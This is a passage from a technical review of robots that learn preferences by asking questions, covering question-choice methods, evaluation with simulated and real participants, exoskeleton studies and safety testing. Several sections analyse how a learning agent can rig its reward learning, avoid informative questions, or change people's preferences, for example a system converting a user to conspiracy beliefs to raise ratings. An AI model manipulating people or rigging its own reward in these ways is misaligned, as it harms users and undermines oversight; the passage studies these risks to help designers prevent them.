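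| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but always the same | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

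In the first two cases, the agent can learn from repeated runs what the parents will say. In the first case, the ordinary agent still makes a pointless trip, because its reward function changes only when it hears the mother's answer. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would make its goal less rewarding, and it earns 4.9 by its own measure.

The counterfactual agent does better partly because of how the experiment is scored. The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose visiting her as the default. The experiment shows that the remedy makes an agent pursue the reward it has been assigned, but choosing the default still means deciding whose wishes count. The agent also needs a good model of what it would have heard had it followed the default.

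### Preference questions under the same test

The method of Myers and colleagues is uninfluenceable as long as its assumptions hold. Each possible world has one fixed ω, which determines the reward function, and Bayes' rule changes only the probabilities of the worlds. The car's choice of questions can make it learn faster or slower, but it can't expect to push its belief in a chosen direction. When it first asks about the lorry, its belief in "hurried" is equally likely to become 0.88 or 0.12, which average to its starting value of 0.50. The method remains uninfluenceable if preferences change for reasons unconnected with the car, provided the car's model allows for the change.

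This no longer holds if the car keeps one belief for two passengers and chooses which of them to ask. By asking the one who enjoys speed, it makes "hurried" more likely, just as the household robot did by asking Sam.

If the car offers only convenient options and ignores the fact that it left others out, its belief about the passenger becomes biased. Suppose it asks whether to overtake or to overtake slightly faster, and treats either answer as a choice of overtaking over slowing down. Its belief that the passenger is hurried then rises to 0.88, whoever the passenger is. A correct response model would compare only the two options offered. If a hurried passenger likes both equally and a cautious one finds the faster version worse by 0.1, the answer "overtake" would lower the belief slightly, to 0.46.

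A response model can also leave out the effect of the robot's behaviour on the answer. Suppose the car moves to the edge of its lane before asking, as if about to pull out, and this makes overtaking seem 0.3 better to either passenger at that moment. With β = 4, the chance of picking overtaking rises from 0.12 to 0.31 for a cautious passenger and from 0.88 to 0.96 for a hurried one. If the car updates as though it had stayed in the middle of the lane, its belief that the passenger is hurried averages 0.60 after the question. If it allowed for its own movement, the two answers would lead to beliefs of 0.76 and 0.05, which again average 0.50 when weighted by how likely each answer is.

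The car in this last example has no incentive to move over because, according to its own model, the movement makes no difference. The error biases what the car learns, but a robot would exploit the error on purpose only if its planning or later training took the effect into account.

### Changed answers and changed preferences

People's answers depend on how a system asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices between clips of behaviour fit the response model that a learning algorithm assumes, without changing the reward function behind those choices. One model compares the total reward in each clip, and another compares regret, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones. People's choices closely matched either model when the researchers showed them the quantities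 it compares or trained them to apply it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models in some settings. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people.

For two single actions in the same state, the regret model is the same as Myers and colleagues' formula, because the difference in regret equals the difference in Q-values. Training people to judge what each action leads to could therefore make their answers more accurate. But a designer could use the same methods to steer people towards answers that suit the robot. People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system.

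It is harder to show that robots change the preferences behind the answers. Franklin and Ashton (2022), in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, argue that a robot which adapts to its user changes what the user does, and that people then come to prefer what they have been doing. They expect robots to influence people more than screens do because robots are physically present. The paper has no new data, but in studies it cites, people changed their initial answers to match those of a group of robots, and were more likely to follow instructions from a robot than from a tablet. These changes in behaviour need not reflect a lasting change in what people want.

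Asking people about their preferences may also change those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A passenger who has never thought about overtaking is likely to have only a weak or uncertain preference about it. Her first answer may partly create a preference that the car treats as pre-existing, and her later answers would then appear to confirm it.

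A robot's influence can also wear off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports online and in-person studies in which existing methods for influencing people's behaviour worked over a handful of interactions but failed as people adapted to the robot. These methods assume that a person always responds to the same robot behaviour in the same way. Because people's responses can change, a response model that includes the robot's influence would also need updating.

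### Rewards that the robot can change

If a robot can change what someone wants, designers have to decide which version of that person it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's reward function to the state of the Markov decision process, so that an action can change both the surroundings and what the person wants. In one of its examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

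Adding up ratings in this way can even favour something the person never wants. In another example, the person always prefers that the system do nothing. She originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced she rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total rating of 50, while influencing her at every step except the last gives 185, because she rates both options higher after being influenced.

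Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious. Judging the system by the person's initial wishes can lock in wishes she would otherwise have abandoned, while judging it by her final wishes leaves it free to change them. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, accepts only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have.

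This rule often leaves the robot no option but to do nothing. Suppose the car's driving could change a passenger from cautious to hurried or back. Staying behind the lorry counts as doing nothing and is worth 0.7 to her in either state. Overtaking is worth only 0.3 to her when she is cautious, and slowing down is worth only 0.5 when she is hurried. No mixture of overtaking and slowing down reaches 0.7 in both states, so the car stays behind every lorry.

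Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable, since even a neutral question can shape a preference, and that designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose maximising estimated well-being subject to constraints on how the system may change a person. One constraint limits conflict between her short-term wants and long-term values, and another limits how much she would later regret the outcome. A weakness of the second constraint is that it depends on her final wishes, which the system may have shaped. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and someone would still have to measure these quantities and set the limits.

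### Short-sighted robots and long-term planners

Deliberate influence usually requires planning. Suppose a cautious passenger would come to like overtaking after three uncomfortable experiences of it. Each one gives her 0.5 less satisfaction than slowing down would, for a total loss of 1.5. After that, her satisfaction is 1.0 at each lorry the car overtakes, compared with 0.8 if she had stayed cautious and the car had slowed down. This gain makes up for the loss after eight more lorries, so a car that maximises her total satisfaction, judged at each lorry by her preferences at the time, would change her preferences if it planned over 11 lorries or more. With a discount factor of 0.8 per lorry, changing them would never be worthwhile.

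Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch, a system that maximises current ratings will cause it once the system's horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon does not guarantee safety, because clickbait earns reward immediately and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of trust. In another of their examples, influencing the person is worthwhile only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

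Most robots that choose their own questions look only a short way ahead. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a robot that chooses each question by considering only its next belief. The EVOI robot is similarly short-sighted about questions. Its Q-values include future rewards, but its designers calculate them for a fixed ω, so the calculation doesn't reward the car for making its passenger easier to please. The concern about deliberate manipulation therefore applies much less to this robot than to one trained to maximise approval over weeks of use.

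A short-sighted robot still has two problems. One is riggable learning, which doesn't require long-term planning, as the robot that always asked Sam showed. The other arises if a manufacturer retrains the Q-values on deployment data. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender system that always picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session. If its owners keep retraining the predictions on the results of its recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system approaches the behaviour of a long-term planner. Similarly, Q-values trained on passengers' satisfaction over several months could include the benefit of changing the passengers, and a car that looked only one decision ahead would act on that benefit.

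### Rules for designers

The first rule is to decide before deployment whose wishes count and how to combine them. The robot can then choose whom to ask based on who is available and who knows the answer, without gaining anything from a change of goal. The drawback is that people can't freely change these decisions later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Ruth and Sam will sometimes want to change the rule about the cook, and they can do so safely if the robot has no part in proposing the change and gains no reward from it.

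Designers should also standardise how the robot behaves when it asks a question. The car can hold its position behind the lorry, randomise the order of the options, and let the passenger reject both. This resembles the counterfactual remedy, with holding position as the default policy. Some influences on the passenger's answer will remain, but they will be easier to include in the response model.

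Manufacturers can test whether the car's behaviour influences passengers' answers by varying that behaviour at random. In a trial on a quiet road, the car would sometimes ask from the middle of its lane and sometimes from the edge. If half the passengers are hurried, 50% of the answers given in the middle should be "overtake", but with the effect assumed earlier, 64% of those given at the edge would be. With 200 answers from each position, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

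This kind of test detects changes in passengers' answers, but it takes longer to tell whether their preferences have changed. A manufacturer could ask passengers about their driving preferences at home before their first ride and again months later, and compare their answers with those of people who had ridden in cars with a different driving style. Until it has such evidence, it should keep long-term satisfaction scores out of the data used to train the car's Q-values.

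## Testing whether the robot has adapted

A robot has adapted to someone if it now serves that person better than it would have without their answers. A test therefore needs two reference scores, one from a robot that asks no questions and one from a robot that knows the person's wishes from the start. For the car behind the lorry, these are 0.65 and 0.90. The tester can then express a robot's improvement over the first score as a share of the gap between the two.

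The table below assumes β = 4, independent answers, and a car that follows the majority of the answers it receives before reaching the lorry.

| Questions | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.65 | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.84 | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.88 | 92% |
| Full knowledge | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

A car that asks three questions scores higher than a car that asks one, even if its questions are no better. To compare methods fairly, the tester varies how often each one asks and plots the average score against the average number of questions. The tester does this by changing the asking threshold c for EVOI and the probability of asking for a robot that asks at random. One method beats another if its curve is higher at the same number of questions. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many questions the expert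 will put up with.

The result also depends on the methods EVOI is compared with. Myers and colleagues used two. The random method asks with a fixed probability at every step, and the uncertainty method asks when the value of the best action is uncertain, a rule adapted from ThriftyDAgger. Testing two hybrids in the driving simulation would separate the effect of EVOI's timing from the effect of its better options. One would use EVOI to decide when to ask but offer the top two actions, as the comparison methods do. The other would ask at random moments but offer the pair with the highest EVOI.

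A test with people also needs a placebo, such as a car that asks questions but ignores the answers. Passengers may feel that a car is adapting to them simply because it asks them questions.

### Simulated experts

A program given the true reward can answer thousands of questions, and the tester can use that reward to score every run exactly. People answer far fewer questions. Wilde and colleagues point out that the 2017 driving system of Sadigh and colleagues used 200 questions in simulation but only ten in its user study.

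Myers and colleagues began with three grid worlds, including one of 8 × 8 squares and one of 15 × 15. The agent had 50 steps to find a hidden goal and could turn left, turn right or move forward. Stepping into lava ended the run. A program that knew the goal answered the questions. The researchers tried about 140 values of c between 0.0001 and 0.1, and varied the settings of the other two methods in the same way. For a given number of questions, EVOI generally scored higher than either of them. The uncertainty method did worse than asking at random.

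Six perfectly chosen and answered questions could identify one square out of 64, and eight could identify one out of 225. The agent needed between five and ten questions before its average score passed 0.5, which suggests that questions about the next turn carry much less information than an ideal question about the goal. The grids were also easy in one respect, because the agent's belief covered every possible goal.

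The driving simulation was a stricter test because the car had to serve passengers whose tasks it had not trained on. Myers and colleagues trained networks for 587 random tasks, gave 100 of them to the car as its library, and used the other 487 as simulated passengers. With c = 0.05, the car asked fewer questions on average using EVOI than using either of the other two methods, and it scored significantly higher, although the researchers had tuned all three methods so that the car would ask about equally often. EVOI also did better than the others when they varied each method's setting over five values.

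This result shows that 100 sampled tasks can cover the others from the same distribution. Real passengers may fall outside that distribution, as the carsick passenger described earlier would. The simulated passengers had learned from the same simulated traffic as the car, so they knew nothing about the road that the car did not. A tester could make the simulation harder by training the passengers' networks in different traffic, or by giving passengers a wish that depends on something missing from the car's reward function.

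### Simulated experts that make mistakes

If a simulated teacher always answers correctly, any method will look better in tests than it will with people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore provides a benchmark with six kinds of simulated teacher, each of which compares short clips of a robot's behaviour.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
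| Noisy | Follows the response model with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to earlier moments, so that one ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as the last |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if their rewards are close |
| Skip | Rejects the question if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |

The mistaken teacher is much less reliable than the expert that Myers and colleagues assume. With β = 10, that expert gives a wrong answer less than 1% of the time when two Q-values differ by 0.5.

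Lee and colleagues used two existing algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, to train robots on two walking and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct answers but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. PEBBLE scored higher in most environments. Surprisingly, the equal and skip teachers were more useful than the perfect one on a hard task with a four-legged walking robot. This is probably because the perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the learner then treats a trivial difference as a real preference.

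Mistakes can also change which of two methods is better. Suppose one car asks a single question before the lorry, and another asks three and follows the majority answer. Each question reduces the passenger's reward by 0.01.

| | Reward after costs, no mistakes | Reward after costs, 10% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Three questions | 0.87 | 0.86 |

A tester would choose the first car after testing only with a perfect passenger, but the second after allowing for mistakes, so it helps to plot a separate curve for each kind of teacher. These teachers should include people who make systematic mistakes, such as the one who gave the direction for the cup when the robot had asked about its gripper. Lee and colleagues change one property of the teacher at a time, which makes the cause of a poor result easier to find. A tester can also combine properties, since a real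 person can be both short-sighted and careless.

In *B-Pref*, asking about the clips with the most uncertain outcome worked better on the four-legged robot than choosing clips at random. This also appears to contradict the grid-world result, but the learner in *B-Pref* used uncertainty to choose what to ask during training, while the grid-world agent used it to decide when to interrupt a run. A method that chooses good training questions may therefore choose bad moments to interrupt.

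### Twenty-two people in a simulated car

Myers and colleagues then repeated the driving experiment online with 22 people. Before driving, each person named a preferred lane and a preferred speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, and said which of the two mattered more. The researchers asked them to express consistent preferences. Each person then answered questions during five drives with each method, in random order and without knowing which method was in use. Each of the last three rows of the table gives the participants' average agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale.

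| Average | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated at consecutive steps | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Share of time in preferred lane | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| The questions offered reasonable options | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| The car adapted to my preferences | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
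| The car drove the way I wanted | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The speed figures are the best evidence that EVOI changed the driving. For someone who wanted to travel at 90 km/h, the average error would be about 7 km/h with EVOI and 13 km/h with the uncertainty method. The difference is about three times its standard error, assuming the two averages are independent. The advantage over asking random questions is smaller, at about twice its standard error. These figures include only the people who cared more about speed than about their lane.

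The lane figures include only the people who put their lane first, and the differences are too small to separate the methods. EVOI leads the uncertainty method by 0.05, which is half the standard error of EVOI's average. EVOI asked clearly fewer questions than the uncertainty method, but only about half a question fewer than random asking, a difference that could easily be chance.

People rated EVOI significantly higher than random asking on all five statements in the questionnaire. EVOI and the uncertainty method differed significantly only on whether the car asked at the important decision points. If the two methods were equally good and the five ratings were independent, at least one difference would be significant by chance about 23% of the time. EVOI scored 5.3 on whether the car had adapted, and the uncertainty method scored 5.1. A study of 22 people can miss a moderate difference,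 but this one gives little reason to think that passengers felt EVOI had adapted to them better than the uncertainty method had.

The uncertainty method was also a weak baseline for the number of questions asked. More than four-fifths of its questions were repeats, so a simple rule against asking the same question twice in a row would have removed most of them. A new comparison should include that rule, and it should also include more recent methods because the 2023 experiments predate household assistants such as the one in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*.

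People's impressions did not always match the car's behaviour. The uncertainty method had the largest speed error, yet people rated its driving and adaptation higher than the random method's. Part of the mismatch may arise because everyone rated the driving, while the speed figure covers only some of the participants. Even so, a tester would have needed both ratings and speed measurements to find the speed error and learn how the questions felt to the people answering them.

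The website could not reproduce the conditions of a real journey. Nobody felt the car swerve or risked missing an appointment. Unlike many real passengers, the participants had also thought about their preferences just before the first question.

### From simulation to a real arm

Myers and colleagues first tested the methods on a simulated robot arm that had to push a block to a place known only to a simulated expert. EVOI asked significantly fewer questions than either of the other two methods and scored significantly higher. It also did better when they varied the settings to compare the methods at similar numbers of questions.

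The researchers then used a real Fetch robot to push a yellow cup to a square of blue tape. The policies came from simulation, and the arm followed waypoints generated by the simulator, which also tracked the cup's position for the policies. A simulated expert answered the preference questions. The researchers report that the robot could push the cup to its goal from starting positions where the method had already succeeded in simulation.

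The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out movements planned this way. It does not test whether a person can answer questions about those movements, or whether the robot can recover when the cup slips. If the real cup had moved further than the simulated one, a robot that relied on the simulator for the cup's position would have continued without adjusting.

Choosing starting positions that had worked in simulation also makes the success rate hard to interpret. Suppose a method succeeds from 60% of starting positions in simulation, and the real arm succeeds from 90% of those. The arm's success rate over all starting positions could be as low as 54%. A full hardware test would draw the starting positions at random, track the cup with a camera, and let a person answer the questions.

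### People wearing the robot

Exoskeletons provide a better test of whether people can answer preference questions about real hardware, because the wearer feels each option before choosing. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) and *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs for them. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used lighter devices that help people move their own hips.

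After the exoskeleton had learned a setting, all four studies checked it with new choices.

| Study | People | Comparisons while learning | What the final check used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | Up to 19 | Gaits with the best, average and worst predicted scores | All three people's rankings matched the predictions |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | Up to 29 | The learned gait and random gaits | People chose the learned gait 20 times out of 24 |
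| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 12 | The learned setting and altered versions of it | Most choices were consistent, but four people failed the check on one feature |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 20 per session | The learned setting and random settings | People chose the learned setting 90.7% of the time |

In the 2019 study, people ranked the three gaits without knowing which was which. If all three people had guessed, the chance of their rankings all matching the predictions would have been 1 in 216. The 2020 study did not tell participants when its final check began, so that they would not change how they answered. Four of its six participants chose the learned gait every time and a fifth chose it three times out of four, but the sixth chose it only once. A test should therefore report results for each person, because a good average can hide the fact that one person's exoskeleton has learned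 the wrong gait.

Comparing the learned setting with random ones is a lenient test. A setting that is better than 90% of the alternatives will win about 90% of these comparisons, even if it is far from the best. Liu and colleagues found that people chose the learned setting less often when the random one was similar to it.

Ramella and colleagues made the check harder by changing the learned peak assistance by 2 newton-metres or its timing by 7% of a stride. The check failed for four of the eight people when the altered feature was the rise time, which is how long the assistance takes to reach its peak. The researchers suggest that people care less about rise time once the peak suits them. Twelve answers may also have been too few to learn six features. Repeating the comparison several times could help decide between these explanations. Someone who doesn't care about the rise time will pick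 each version about half the time, while someone whose preference the exoskeleton has missed will keep picking the altered one.

Liu and colleagues also measured physical effort, and found that people used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy walking with the learned assistance than without the exoskeleton. Only two or three people took part in these trials, which also tested the exoskeleton with its assistance switched off. Adding a comparison with one standard setting for everyone would have shown how much of the saving came from learning individual preferences.

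These studies suggest that people can give useful answers about how a machine feels, but the answers take time. In Ramella and colleagues' study, each comparison took 20 seconds of walking with one setting, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other, so all 12 took nine minutes. Liu and colleagues' sessions averaged about 21 minutes. In the 2019 study, people struggled to remember more than two trials at once, so the researchers had them compare each gait only with the one before. A passenger in a car cannot try both overtaking and slowing down behind the same lorry. The exoskeletons also asked their questions on a fixed schedule, so none of these studies tested a robot that decides when to interrupt.

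All the participants were able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and a person who cannot feel their legs may also need a different kind of question.

### A planted change

None of the 2023 experiments changed the expert's preferences or the surroundings during a run. A robot could do well in all of them and still keep using outdated answers after its user changed her mind. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues named changing preferences as a problem for future work. A tester can study it directly by causing a change at a known moment.

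In simulation, the passenger could be hurried for 50 lorries and cautious for the next 50. The tester would measure how many lorries it takes for the car to make the right choice nine times out of ten, how much reward it loses in the meantime, and how many questions it asks. The tester also needs runs in which the passenger's preference doesn't change, to count the unnecessary questions.

In a study with people, the tester can assign each participant a preference, as in CRED's user study, and then replace it halfway through. A participant might first imagine that she is late for a meeting, then receive a message that the meeting has been cancelled. The tester then knows when the preference changed and how the robot should behave. In a longer study, participants could record their own changes of mind in a diary, and the tester could compare the entries with the robot's belief.

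A second test should change the surroundings but keep the person's goal the same. If the tester wets the warehouse floor, the robot should push more gently but keep the same belief about where the box belongs. The tester has to record this belief as well as the box's final position, because a robot that learned the wrong goal from the expert's answers could still put the box in the right place by luck.

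### Questions per hour

The number of questions per run is useful for comparing methods on the same task, but it is a poor measure of the burden on a person in daily use. Eight questions in an hour's drive may be acceptable, but eight in a two-minute test drive is a rate of 240 an hour. That rate should fall as the car learns, so a deployment test should run long enough to compare the first hour with the tenth.

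The tester should report the largest number of questions asked in any minute as well as the hourly average, because six questions in one minute at a busy junction are harder to answer than six spread over an hour. The count should include questions that the person ignored or answered too late, since these interrupt without helping. Interruptions add up when one person supervises several robots, so five robots that each ask 12 questions an hour will interrupt their supervisor once a minute on average.

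### Harm while the robot is learning

A robot can score well on average and still make a few serious mistakes. Suppose two cars each pass 100 lorries and lose 10 units of reward in total. One loses 0.1 units at every lorry, which the passenger may barely notice. The other loses nothing at 98 lorries and 5 units at each of the remaining two, perhaps because it swerved hard with a passenger who has an injured neck. The tester should count large losses separately and report the worst loss for any single person.

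The options in a question also need checking, because the expert may pick either one by mistake. Both hip-exoskeleton studies limited this risk before anyone put the device on. Ramella and colleagues kept peak assistance between 5 and 8 newton-metres to avoid discomfort, and Liu and colleagues restricted every setting to a range they had chosen as safe. A car could similarly exclude any manoeuvre that leaves too little room, whatever the passenger prefers. The tester can then count how often the car offers an option that an independent safety check would reject.

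It takes many drives to show that serious incidents are rare. If a car completes 300 drives without one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100 drives, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the car would have to complete about 30,000 drives without a serious incident. Most of these drives would have to be simulated, with hardware tests to check that the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one.
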